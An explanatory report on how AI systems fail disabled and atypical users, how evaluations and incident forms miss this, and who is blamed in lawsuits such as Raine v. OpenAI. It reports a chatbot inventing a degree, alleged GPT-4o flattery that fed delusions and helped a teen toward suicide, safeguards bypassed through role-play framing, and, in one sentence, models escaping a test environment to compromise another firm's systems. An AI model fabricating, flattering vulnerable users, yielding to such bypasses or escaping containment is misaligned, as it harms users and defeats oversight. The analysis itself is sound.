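*Understanding Human-AI Misalignment in LLM-Based Job-Seeking Support for Neurodivergent Users* (Hall, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied a chatbot already in use. Mentra, an employment platform for neurodivergent people (those whose minds work atypically, as in autism or ADHD), built it on GPT-4. The researchers read 348 chat logs from 271 users, 60% of them autistic, and interviewed 15 neurodivergent people.

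The chatbot had access to each user's work history, skills, interests and diagnosis. In one cover letter, it invented a degree in graphic design. In others, it described people as quick learners who thrive in fast-paced environments. Some participants found this alienating because they wanted to avoid such environments. The chatbot also missed preferences that the profile only implied, such as wanting freelance work.

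When users sent vague or anxious messages, the chatbot tended to give generic advice without asking what they meant. People who knew more about AI could often correct it with explicit instructions. Others lacked the confidence to do so, and some took the chatbot's misleading description of them as a sign of their own shortcomings, in effect applying the individual model of disability to themselves.

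Hall and colleagues trace some failures to the chatbot and others to users who were unsure of their goals or of what the chatbot could do. They want the chatbot to explain its suggestions and help users work out what they want. The logs support this account of how conversations went wrong. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot failed neurodivergent people more often than others, and some failures, such as an invented degree, would be a problem for any applicant.

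The logs show something that a test of finished cover letters would miss, because a recruiter might rate "thrives in fast-paced environments" highly, as might a rater who has never met the applicant. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026), a study of social media posts about autistic people's use of ChatGPT, describes a similar conflict. The posts suggest that ChatGPT helps people get by in settings designed for others. But it may also automate masking, the practice of hiding autistic traits to fit in, and so wear away the user's own voice.

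### The wheelchair user who moves backwards

Some people are unusual even within their group. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025), a submission to the US government, mentions a woman who propels her wheelchair backwards with her feet. A self-driving car that failed to recognize her could kill her.

The case comes from Jutta Treviranus, a Canadian designer whose friend moved this way. By her account, she tested several self-driving vehicle models on data of her friend crossing a road, and all of them would have driven on. The developers told her to come back after they had trained the models on more wheelchair users. When she did, the models gave the same result with greater confidence. Most wheelchair users face the way they are going, so the new examples had presumably taught the models a rule that was wrong for her friend.

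This happened in simulation, so nobody was hurt, and it is a single anecdote with no published error rate. But it shows a limit of reporting scores by group. After the second round of training, the models may well have become better at recognizing wheelchair users in general, so their score for that group could have gone up while the danger to this woman remained.

### Quality-of-service harm

When a system works less well for some people because of who they are or how they do things, researchers call it a quality-of-service harm. The person has to put in extra work to get the same result, or gives up on the service. Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025), in *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, found this to be the largest category in a review of 76 publications. They recorded 175 instances of harm and sorted them into five categories that other researchers had developed:

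| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Representational | An image generator uses a wheelchair as its main sign of disability |
| Allocative | Exam software treats a student's uncontrolled eye movements as suspicious |
| Quality of service | A face login recognizes a wheelchair user's cat but not the user |
| Interpersonal | Facebook suggests brain injury groups to a woman with a brain injury |
| Societal | A chatbot says that someone can't play basketball because he uses a wheelchair |

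The woman with the cat could usually log in if she got out of her wheelchair and onto the floor. A test that recorded only whether she eventually logged in would count this as a success.

Wang and colleagues added three patterns they found to be specific to disability. The first is that AI systems can make the medical model seem like the only way to think about disability. The second is the rushed adoption of assistive technology, for example when an organization replaces a sign language interpreter with a cheap and inaccurate automatic translator. A test might show that the translator had improved since last year, but it wouldn't measure what the deaf person lost when the interpreter was replaced. The third is that some users can't check a system's output.

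Their counts show what researchers and participants have written about, mostly between 2019 and 2023. Some instances came from real products and others from research prototypes or hypothetical cases. The size of a category therefore doesn't show how often that harm happens.

### Users who cannot check the output

Suppose, using invented rates, that an app makes a serious mistake in 10% of its image descriptions. If sighted users notice nine out of ten mistakes, 1% of the descriptions mislead them. If blind users notice one in ten, 9% mislead them. The app's accuracy is 90% for everyone, but its mistakes are nine times as likely to mislead a blind user.

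*AI Safety and Disability* (Dodd, 2026), a review of accessibility research, describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues asked a model to describe the same picture several times and showed blind and low-vision participants where the descriptions differed. Participants identified an average of 2.62 unreliable claims, compared with 0.53 when they had only one description. Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred seeing the variations.

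Comparing repeated descriptions works when a model makes different mistakes each time. Suppose the first description mentions a bus stop that isn't there. If the model has a 20% chance of inventing it on each attempt, two more descriptions will both repeat the mistake only 4% of the time. If the chance is 90%, they will both repeat it 81% of the time, and the agreement may make the user more confident in something false.

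Blind people have also developed their own checks. In one study that Dodd describes, 19 blind participants compared AI tools, searched the web and asked follow-up questions. But when eight blind and visually impaired people tried ChatGPT's video assistant, it sometimes gave up a correct answer because the user had challenged it in a follow-up. A test that asks each question once would count the first answer as correct and miss the later error.

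### What the Model Spec Evals leave out

In March 2026, OpenAI published Model Spec Evals, a set of tests meant to cover the rules in the Model Spec with a small number of representative examples. Covering many rules briefly is a sensible way to find the ones a model often breaks, and publishing the tests lets outsiders see what OpenAI checked.

A small sample often misses problems that affect few people. Suppose that one user in 50 often leaves out small words. If OpenAI tested a rule on five real messages chosen at random, the chance that none came from such a user would be 90% (0.98⁵). It would need 149 messages for a 95% chance of including at least one from such a user. People who write examples by hand may do worse than random selection, because they naturally think of a typical user when they want a representative one.

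Even if the tests included these users in proportion to their numbers, a model's failures with them would barely change its score. About ten messages in a set of 500 would come from them, so a model that got all ten wrong would lose only 2 percentage points. A reader who saw 86% instead of 88% would not know why.

The tests also reflect the document's judgments. The wrong album is arguably a feature under the 2025 Model Spec, so a grader who checks the answer against that document could reasonably pass it. The Model Spec may not cover a voice product's silence limit, so the tests may not either.

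OpenAI could improve the tests without adding many new rules or scenarios. For each existing scenario, it could ask people such as those with aphasia or those writing in a third language to put the user's request in their own words. If the model passed the standard version but failed a reworded one, the wording would be the likely cause.

### Have newer models closed the gaps?

Many of the models in these studies are old. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 were current in 2024, so we can't assume that a chatbot in late 2026 would mock Alexei. *Sense and Sensitivity* was published in September 2026, but the large drop it found was for GPT-4o, which is also a 2024 model.

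Some gaps were small or fixable. GPT-4 gave nearly the same science answers to all four users in the matched test, and Lea and colleagues removed most of the dictation errors for people who stutter. Both cases are evidence that a system doesn't have to fail atypical users in order to serve everyone else.

Newer models don't always remove differences in performance between groups, though. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) asked models about places in different neighborhoods. The rate of invented information fell from 35.2% with GPT-4o-mini to 24.3% with GPT-6 Luna, and from 31.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 23.5% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Accuracy and coverage still varied with residents' education and income. Web access significantly reduced invention in only two of five cities. This evidence concerns neighborhoods rather than how people write, but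 it is a reason to test each new model by group instead of assuming that overall improvements reach everyone.

### What a better test would report

At a minimum, a test should report results by group. Suppose that 2% of users have aphasia. An old model correctly interprets 60% of their messages and 95% of everyone else's, for an average of 94.3%. A new model correctly interprets 40% and 96%, for an average of 94.9%. The developer would announce an improvement, although the new model misinterprets 60% of messages from people with aphasia, up from 40%.

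Worst-group performance, the score for the group that a system serves least well, would reveal this immediately. Developers can train for this score as well as report it, but small samples can make it misleadingly low. Suppose a model understands 90% of the messages each group writes, and a test samples 50 messages from each of 20 groups. By chance alone, the lowest group score will typically be about 81%. Before deciding that the model fails this group, the tester should test it again with new messages from the same people.

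Someone also has to choose the groups, and might start with people who stammer, people with aphasia, people writing in a third language and people in distress. The example of the woman who moves backwards shows why the tester should also read individual failures and let users report problems that no group label would predict.

Testing with real users matters most, but simulated users cost less, can be tested for as long as needed, and don't require anyone to disclose a disability. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026), for example, measured how models changed their responses when the system prompt described neurodivergence, without involving any human subjects. Such a test can show whether a response changed in structure or only on the surface, but not whether a neurodivergent person would find the new version easier to use.

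Bean and colleagues tested simulated patients as well as real participants, and the simulations did not predict the failures that occurred with people. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) points to a more general weakness. It compared four language models with a simple method for predicting how individuals had answered two large social surveys. The simple method, which looked up the usual answer for people with the same demographic traits, did at least as well as the models on the General Social Survey. On the World Values Survey, it beat every model by 13.9 to 21.8 points when the models gave a single answer. If models can't reproduce ordinary differences between people, they probably can't stand in for someone whose way of writing is rare in their training data.

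Simulations are still useful for finding faults. If extra spaces change a model's medical advice, the developer has something to fix, whether or not the spaces came from a real patient. Passing a simulated test is much weaker evidence that the model works for real users, because simulated users may not make the same mistakes or choose the same words. A developer could use thousands of simulated messages to find obvious problems, then watch a smaller number of real people try to complete a task. For the woman with the album, the developer should record whether she ended up with her sister's jokes, how many attempts it took, and whether she could tell when the model had got it wrong.

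## How do incident reports record what went wrong?

Testers miss some failures, which users then encounter. Anyone who writes an incident report has to decide what to enter as the cause. Hospitals, airlines and makers of medical devices have dealt with this problem for decades, and they found that explanations often name the person closest to the failure and go no further.

### From user error to use error

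Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because two drugs come in nearly identical vials. The psychologist James Reason (2000) described two ways to explain such a mistake. Under the person approach, the hospital attributes it to the nurse's carelessness or forgetfulness, and retrains or disciplines her. Under the system approach, the hospital accepts that people will always make some mistakes, so it looks for what made this one easy to make and why nothing caught it. It might then store the vials on different shelves.

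Reason objected that the person approach separates an unsafe act from its surroundings, which makes it easy to overlook how often different people make the same mistake. If three nurses pick up the wrong vial in three years, and each is replaced, the next nurse still has to tell the same two vials apart.

Oliver's rewritten survey questions similarly moved attention from the hand to the jar. But the nurse made a slip that she would have avoided on most days, whereas the man who stammers talks to his phone as he always does. To cover him, a system approach has to allow for differences between people as well as occasional mistakes.

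Medical device engineers have come closer to this by replacing the term "user error" with "use error". The international usability standard for medical devices, IEC 62366-1 (2015), defines a use error as a user's action, or lack of action, that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. A note adds that a mismatch between the user, the interface, the task and the setting can cause such errors. If dictation software were a medical device, the man's two seconds of silence would be a use error because he expected the program to send his whole message, but the term wouldn't imply that he did anything wrong.

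The standard separately defines abnormal use as a deliberate act or omission that goes against normal use and that no further reasonable change to the interface could control. Sabotage is an example. A woman with a tremor might press a touchscreen with her knuckle although the manual tells her to use a fingertip. She does this deliberately and against the instructions, but it isn't abnormal use because the manufacturer could make the buttons bigger.

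### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can end up taking the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. The nose rose so far that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

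French investigators described a combination of causes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane. The pilots did make a fatal mistake, but Elish argues that under the rules, the crew was the only part of the system that could officially have failed. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, and this one had met that standard.

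Elish doesn't think moral crumple zones form after every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. The public learned of these accidents nearly two years after the first one, by which time months of inquiry had traced them to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicized accident, which is when people write the first reports.

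### What the forms have room for

The AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, is a public collection of harms and near harms. Its editors review each incident, and annotators then classify it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a reporting framework that it hopes governments will share. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the framework's 29 criteria, seven of which are mandatory. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft form for companies.

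| | Cause | Affected person | What the user did |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Known and potential technical failures | Alleged harmed parties; whether the harm fell unevenly, for example by disability | Mostly in the attached news reports |
| OECD framework | Required choice from a list; optional links to the training data or model | Optional choice from a list, such as "consumer", "children" or "workers" | "Human error", under cause; optional box for unintended or wrongful use |
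| EU draft form | What went wrong with the system; likely causality; the company's view of the root causes | Estimated number of users affected | No separate field |

The AI Incident Database allows the most detail. According to Perset and colleagues, one of its taxonomies has 70 criteria, mostly about the harm and its setting, and another has 18 about the system's goals, its methods and the causes of its failure. An annotator could use the first to record that the harm fell on disabled people and the second to record a problem with the training data. A reader would still have to work out from the text how the two were connected.

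On the OECD form, the reporter must choose how the system relates to the incident. The options include "direct cause", "contributing factor", "failure to act" and "human error", and the reporter can choose several and add an explanation. Perset and colleagues describe user errors as mistakes "often due to misunderstanding of outputs, improper inputs, or lack of training". Someone could easily classify "Th-Th-Thursday" as an improper input. The reporter could instead choose "failure to act", which covers problems that the system "was expected to handle", but it isn't clear that this option applies if the developer never expected anyone to stammer.

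Some of the options also combine very different cases. "Human error" includes mistakes by developers, operators and users, so a count of reports with this label would mix a data scientist's flawed training data with a user's typing mistake. "Overreliance and intentional misuse" is also a single option, so a blind woman who trusts a wrong description of a picture could get the same label as someone who uses facial recognition to spy on people. Perset and colleagues define overreliance as involving a user "disregarding proper oversight", but the blind woman had no way to check the picture.

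A reporter can enter a disability only under "other" or in the free text. An optional field for problems with training data suits the dictation case well, but a user who stammers can't know which recordings the developer used.

### What counts as serious in the EU

Under the AI Act's *Article 73*, companies that provide high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to the authorities. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

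- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), an incident is a cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. Both the man's silence and the program's time limit would pass this test. But in the next paragraph the Commission excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users".

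Whether this excludes an atypical user depends on who was supposed to anticipate that user's behavior. The Act also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behavior, and the Commission keeps such misuse within the reporting duty. Anyone who has met people who stammer can foresee long pauses in speech, so a company should not be able to call them unexpected just because it never tested for them. The draft doesn't rule out that argument, though, and the company makes the initial decision about whether an incident is reportable, with a box on the form for its reasons if it concludes that the incident isn't.

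The definition of an incident in EU medical device law explicitly includes "use-error due to ergonomic features". The Commission quotes this definition in a footnote, but the draft guidance on AI has no equivalent phrase.

Suppose an employer uses an AI system for voice interviews with job applicants, and the system marks down a man who stammers because it treats pauses as a lack of knowledge. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists recruitment tools as high-risk, so the reporting duty could apply. The Commission describes a malfunction as a system not performing as intended, or falling short of the performance the company stated in its technical documentation. If the company stated an average accuracy of 90% and the system achieves it, the system has met its standard, as the autopilot on Flight 447 did, and the company can argue that nothing malfunctioned.

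The rejection could instead count as a breach of fundamental rights. But the Commission wants breaches reported only if they interfere significantly with rights "on a large scale". Its examples involve ethnicity, gender, names and neighborhoods, but not disability. One rejected applicant probably wouldn't be enough, though a pattern of rejecting people who stammer might be. An authority would have to compare reports to find that pattern, and the draft form records how many users an incident affected but not what they had in common.

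These rules are still being developed. The Commission took comments on the draft until November 7, 2025, and planned to develop the guidance in 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a notice reposted by the European Office of Cyprus. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. A few days earlier, the AI Omnibus, an amending law, came into force and delayed most of the high-risk obligations, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the delayed obligations, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

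Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty and form. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) discusses a July 2026 case that OpenAI disclosed to European regulators, in which its models escaped a test environment and compromised part of another company's infrastructure. A phone that makes the wrong photo album for a woman with aphasia is very different from either kind of reportable incident.

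### One crash, two reports

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. She wasn't using the car. Whether or not she had an impairment, she was atypical for this system because she was crossing in the middle of the road with a bicycle. The woman who moves her wheelchair backwards was atypical for Treviranus's simulated cars in the same way.

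A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Elish recounts that within days the local police chief thought Uber would probably not be at fault and raised the possibility of charging the driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognize the pedestrian. Uber's software also disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. In their final report in 2019, the investigators found that Uber had not designed the system to consider pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, and that the driver had been looking at her phone.

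Here are two ways to fill in some of the OECD's fields for this crash:

| Field | What did people do wrong? | What did the system fail to allow for? |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A driver looking at her phone did not brake for a pedestrian outside a crosswalk | A test car did not recognize a woman walking a bicycle, and its emergency braking was off |
| How the system relates to the incident | Human error (operator); overreliance | Contributing factor; failure to act; human error (developer) |
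| Unintended or wrongful use | Yes: the driver did not watch the road | Left blank |
| Affected stakeholder | General public | General public; other: person walking a bicycle across the road |
| Link to the AI model | Left blank | Yes: it did not consider pedestrians outside crosswalks |
| Action taken | Prosecutors charged the driver | Uber kept the Volvo's emergency braking on in later tests |

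Both versions are accurate and could be complete, because the blank fields are optional. As in the dictation case, an engineer searching for design faults would find only the second version, while someone studying distracted safety drivers would find only the first. That person might reasonably complain that the second version leaves out a driver who wasn't doing her job.

A careful reporter would combine them, as the OECD's rules allow, but a hurried one may stop at the first explanation that seems sufficient. Under the AI Act, a company has ten days to report a death, so its first report on a crash like this would have come well before the investigators' findings. However, the draft EU form allows for follow-up and final reports.

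Even the combined report lists the driver's error and the software's error separately, with no place to describe the mismatch between the pedestrian and the system. Two short fields would help, one for what the person did and one for what the developer had assumed people would do. For the crash, the entries would be "walked a bicycle across the middle of the road" and "pedestrians use crosswalks". For the dictation program, they would be "paused for two seconds" and "speakers pause for less than a second and a half". A user could fill in the first field and the developer the second, without either having to decide who was at fault.

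### Failures that never become incidents

A report also needs an event to describe. Laura Forlano, a design researcher with type 1 diabetes, used a "smart" insulin pump and sensor system from 2018 to 2022. She transcribed its alarm history from July 2019 for *Living in an Algorithmic Error* (Forlano, 2026). On the morning of July 7, the system displayed "Calibrate now" at 6:06, 7:11 and 8:16, and at 8:56 she had to replace the sensor. The new sensor took up to two hours to warm up and then needed calibrating too.

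That month Forlano received 286 alerts and alarms. Only 65 concerned urgent medical problems, while the other 221 were instructions to look after the device. A blood sugar reading of 80 was normal and 79 was too low, so a difference of one point could interrupt her sleep for several hours. She developed a fear of sleeping, though she also writes that the device keeps her alive.

If each alert took five minutes to deal with (an invented figure), the total would be almost 24 hours in a month. No single alert would look like an incident, and most were presumably correct, since the sensor did need calibrating. Forlano calls the accumulated effect "microviolence". She quotes the communications scholar Mike Ananny, who asks why some people see an error where others see "a system working as intended".

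Forlano's log is good evidence of how often the device interrupted her. Her field notes on sleep and mood describe one person, so they can't show how common such problems are, and an incident database wouldn't show it either. The OECD's definition of an incident includes a series of events and harm to health, so in principle she could file one report for the whole month. But she would have to recognize her tiredness as an incident, choose a type of harm and rate its severity. EU authorities would be even less likely to hear about it under the AI Act, because the Commission limits the Act's incident reports for medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights.

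Other failures go unreported because the user accepts the blame. Some job seekers whom Hall and colleagues interviewed took a chatbot's misleading description of them as a sign of their own shortcomings. Elish similarly worries that people who think they are at fault won't use their legal rights. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor can't easily make up for these missing reports, since it was built to find incidents through reputable news outlets, and few of these would cover a woman's wrong photo album.

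### Deliberate abuse and negligence

Incident reports can also miss causes if they record only what the system failed to allow for. An OECD blog post, *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, opens with a scammer who deceived a woman by posing as Brad Pitt. A report on this case would have to mention the scammer, even though the image generator may also have failed to allow for fraud and the developer might be able to do something about that.

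Companies can benefit from the same omission. After the American nuclear plant at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, early news coverage blamed the operators. Elish points out that managers had ignored a filter problem for weeks and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves. An official explanation of "system failure" would have been fairer to the operators, but it could also have protected the managers.

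Reason thought some actions still deserve blame. He thought people will report mistakes only in what he called a just culture, where they agree on the line between blameless and blameworthy actions. For users, the distinction between use error and abnormal use is one such line. The line is harder to draw for developers, because an engineer who chose a silence limit in good faith and one who ignored complaints about it may have written the same code.

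What a report should record also depends on its purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists the policy goal first among seven dimensions on which such systems can differ. A promise not to punish people may bring in more reports when the goal is learning, but it may defeat the purpose when the goal is accountability. The Commission wants its reports to provide both an early warning and "clear accountability". It tries to reduce the conflict by stating on the draft form that submitting a report is not a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident.

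Keeping cause, fault and the duty to fix in separate fields would reduce it further. The scammer's intent would go under fault and the missing safeguard under cause, so neither would replace the other. Courts can decide fault later, as they are now doing in lawsuits over chatbots, but they need evidence of what the company knew. The draft EU form has a field for the date the company learned an incident was reportable, but none for earlier complaints about the same problem, which would be the best evidence of negligence.

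## When a vulnerable user is harmed, who is held responsible?

A court has to decide who was at fault before it awards damages, whereas an incident report can leave that question open. Since 2024, families and users have sued chatbot companies over deaths, suicide attempts and delusions, and lawyers on each side have had to argue publicly about who or what was at fault. The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025.

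### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam used ChatGPT for schoolwork and for his interests in music, jiu-jitsu and Japanese comics, according to the Los Angeles Times article *ChatGPT pulled teen into a 'dark and hopeless place'* (2025). Later he began asking it about suicide. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They allege that GPT-4o gave Adam information he could use to harm himself, discouraged him from seeking help and offered to help him write a suicide note.

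Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes Adam's parents calling his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" rather than an "unforeseen edge case". They say that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages, and that ChatGPT itself mentioned suicide 1,275 times.

The parents also blame the Model Spec. They say it required GPT-4o to refuse self-harm requests and offer crisis resources, but also to "assume best intentions" and not ask users to clarify their intent. They say Adam could get past the model's warnings by claiming he was just "building a character". If they are right, assuming good intentions, a default that protects people who write oddly, was dangerous for Adam because he was hiding what he meant.

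OpenAI answered in November 2025 that any harm came at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. OpenAI's terms of use barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred everyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI also blamed his "failure to heed warnings" and other people's failure to respond to "his obvious signs of distress".

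The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

Both sides were quoting from a chat history that the public could not read in full. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that the parents had quoted selectively and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. The 100 referrals support either side, since they suggest that Adam ignored many warnings but also that the model recognized the danger many times and continued the conversation. The context matters because what the model wrote after each referral is better evidence than the number of referrals.

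In February 2026, a judge put the case under common management with eleven others, in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported common management and the Raines opposed it. The judge paused all twelve cases until a new judge could take over. By December 1, 2026, the new judge, Ethan Schulman, was managing 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No court has decided whether OpenAI is liable for Adam's death.

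### Users who say a chatbot fed their delusions

Seven of the other lawsuits were filed on November 6, 2025. Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin, who are between 30 and 48, sued over their own injuries. Joseph Ceccanti's wife sued over his death at 48. Their lawyers blame ChatGPT for what they call "AI-related delusional disorder".

In the petition that the San Francisco Superior Court granted, these lawyers say ChatGPT made users dependent by remembering intimate details, imitating human empathy, being available at all hours, and flattering them. All the cases in the petition involve GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025, the month an update made the model excessively flattering.

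On the users' own part, the lawyers write that chatbots can cause psychosis in "unsuspecting users", but also that chatbots may worsen an existing illness. A user who already had a diagnosis has to rely on the second claim.

One such user, a disabled Californian with bipolar disorder, sued in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking and behavior (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*). He had shared intense delusions with the chatbot. He says that, because it lacked safeguards, it drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

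In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The executor of her estate has sued separately. OpenAI can argue that Soelberg misused ChatGPT, but it can hardly argue that his mother ignored a warning, because she took no part in the conversations.

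### What courts have decided

Almost everything in these lawsuits is still allegation. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) and Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) describe three rulings in related cases:

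| Case | What the judge decided | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| A mother's suit against Character.AI, another chatbot company | The app is a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it | Whether the design was defective |
| Soelberg's estate against OpenAI | The federal case may continue alongside the state one | Whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths |
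| An anonymous woman against OpenAI | OpenAI had to keep her ex-boyfriend's account locked until May 6, 2026 | Whether ChatGPT fueled his delusions about her |

The Character.AI ruling matters because of strict product liability, under which a company must pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside that rule. Courts have typically seen software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The ruling supports the opposite view, but it came from a federal trial court at an early stage, and a California judge is free to disagree. If OpenAI wins this argument, the families can still try to prove negligence, meaning that the company did not take reasonable care.

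OpenAI also invokes Section 230, a federal law that largely protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. It is uncertain whether the law covers text that a company's own model generates.

### Whom does a product have to be safe for?

California courts use two main tests for a design defect. The Raines rely on the consumer-expectation test, under which a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test has much the same weakness as OpenAI's assumption of an average, reasonable human being. It could miss a danger to someone in a manic episode, because an ordinary adult may find the same flattering chatbot mildly annoying but harmless.

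Under the risk-benefit test, the court weighs a design's dangers against its advantages and considers whether a safer design was feasible. Harm to unusual users counts under this test even if ordinary consumers are safe. The lawyers' petition puts ChatGPT's weekly users at over 700 million in August 2025. If flattery could seriously harm one in 10,000 of them (an invented rate), 70,000 people would be at risk. Such users are rare, but a company this size should expect to have them. The benefits also grow with the number of users, so the result depends mostly on how much protecting this group would burden everyone else.

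A failure-to-warn claim alleges that a company did not disclose risks it knew about or should have known about. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide in Lebanon in April 2026, told reporters, "If my son knew that there was a risk, he wouldn't have touched it." OpenAI could point to its many referrals to help in Adam's case. But referring a user to a crisis line responds to his own state and doesn't tell him about the risks of ChatGPT, which is the warning Habib wanted.

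American courts have dealt with a similar problem in products that cause allergic reactions. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, calls for a warning when a substantial number of people are allergic to an ingredient, and a smaller number can be enough if the reaction is severe. The maker therefore has to expect sensitive customers. But a warning leaves the customer to adapt, and someone in a manic episode may be unable to act on it. The *Restatement* also holds that a warning does not excuse a design that the maker could reasonably have made safer.

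Sometimes the request itself reveals that the user is vulnerable. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Almost anyone who asks for such a schedule takes the drug and could be harmed by reducing it, so a developer can't judge the risk by the average user, who doesn't take it.

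### Misuse and comparative fault

A customer who breaks the rules can still win a case against the company. Under American product law, as under the EU's AI Act, companies are expected to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse. In California, misuse is a complete defense only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it.

This is probably why OpenAI used the word "unforeseeable", but that word seems the weakest part of its answer. OpenAI's terms prohibited using ChatGPT for suicide and bypassing its safeguards. The company also says GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before release. This suggests OpenAI foresaw both the danger and that users might try to bypass the safeguards. It could still argue that it took reasonable precautions, which is a better defense.

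Comparative fault may help OpenAI more. Particle's *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* lists it among the company's defenses. A jury gives each party a percentage of the blame, and the injured person's share reduces the award. In a hypothetical case, a family's losses total $10 million, and the jury assigns 60% of the blame to the company, 25% to the user and 15% to other people. The company would pay $6 million, leaving aside a special California rule for financial losses. If the jury accepted OpenAI's main argument, that ChatGPT did not cause the death, the company would pay nothing.

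The percentages resemble the division of the 25 points of dictation error, but jurors are judging conduct rather than measuring causes. They compare what the user did with what a reasonable person would have done, so their verdict depends heavily on how the law defines that person. A child has to be only as careful as a reasonable child of the same age, intelligence and experience. A blind adult has to be as careful as a reasonable blind adult. The *Restatement* makes no such allowance for an adult's mental illness, although some courts are more lenient when the ill person is the one suing.

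A jury could therefore compare Adam with other 16-year-olds, but compare a 48-year-old who had delusions with someone thinking clearly. Comparative fault is the legal idea in these cases that comes closest to treating vulnerability as the user's own defect.

Suicide adds another difficulty because courts have traditionally seen it as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causes to anyone else. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court recognized an exception when a defendant's negligence causes a mental illness that makes the suicidal impulse uncontrollable. This gives families a reason to describe their relatives in medical terms. The lawyers' petition attributes all five deaths in it, including Adam's, to harms "such as AI-related delusional disorder", although none of these lawyers represented Adam's parents by then.

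OpenAI gives a partly social explanation when it blames other people for not responding to Adam's distress. On this account, his surroundings failed him, but ChatGPT was not part of them. Neither side consistently follows the individual model or the social model, and each uses whichever one moves responsibility away from itself or its clients.

### Taking the victim as found

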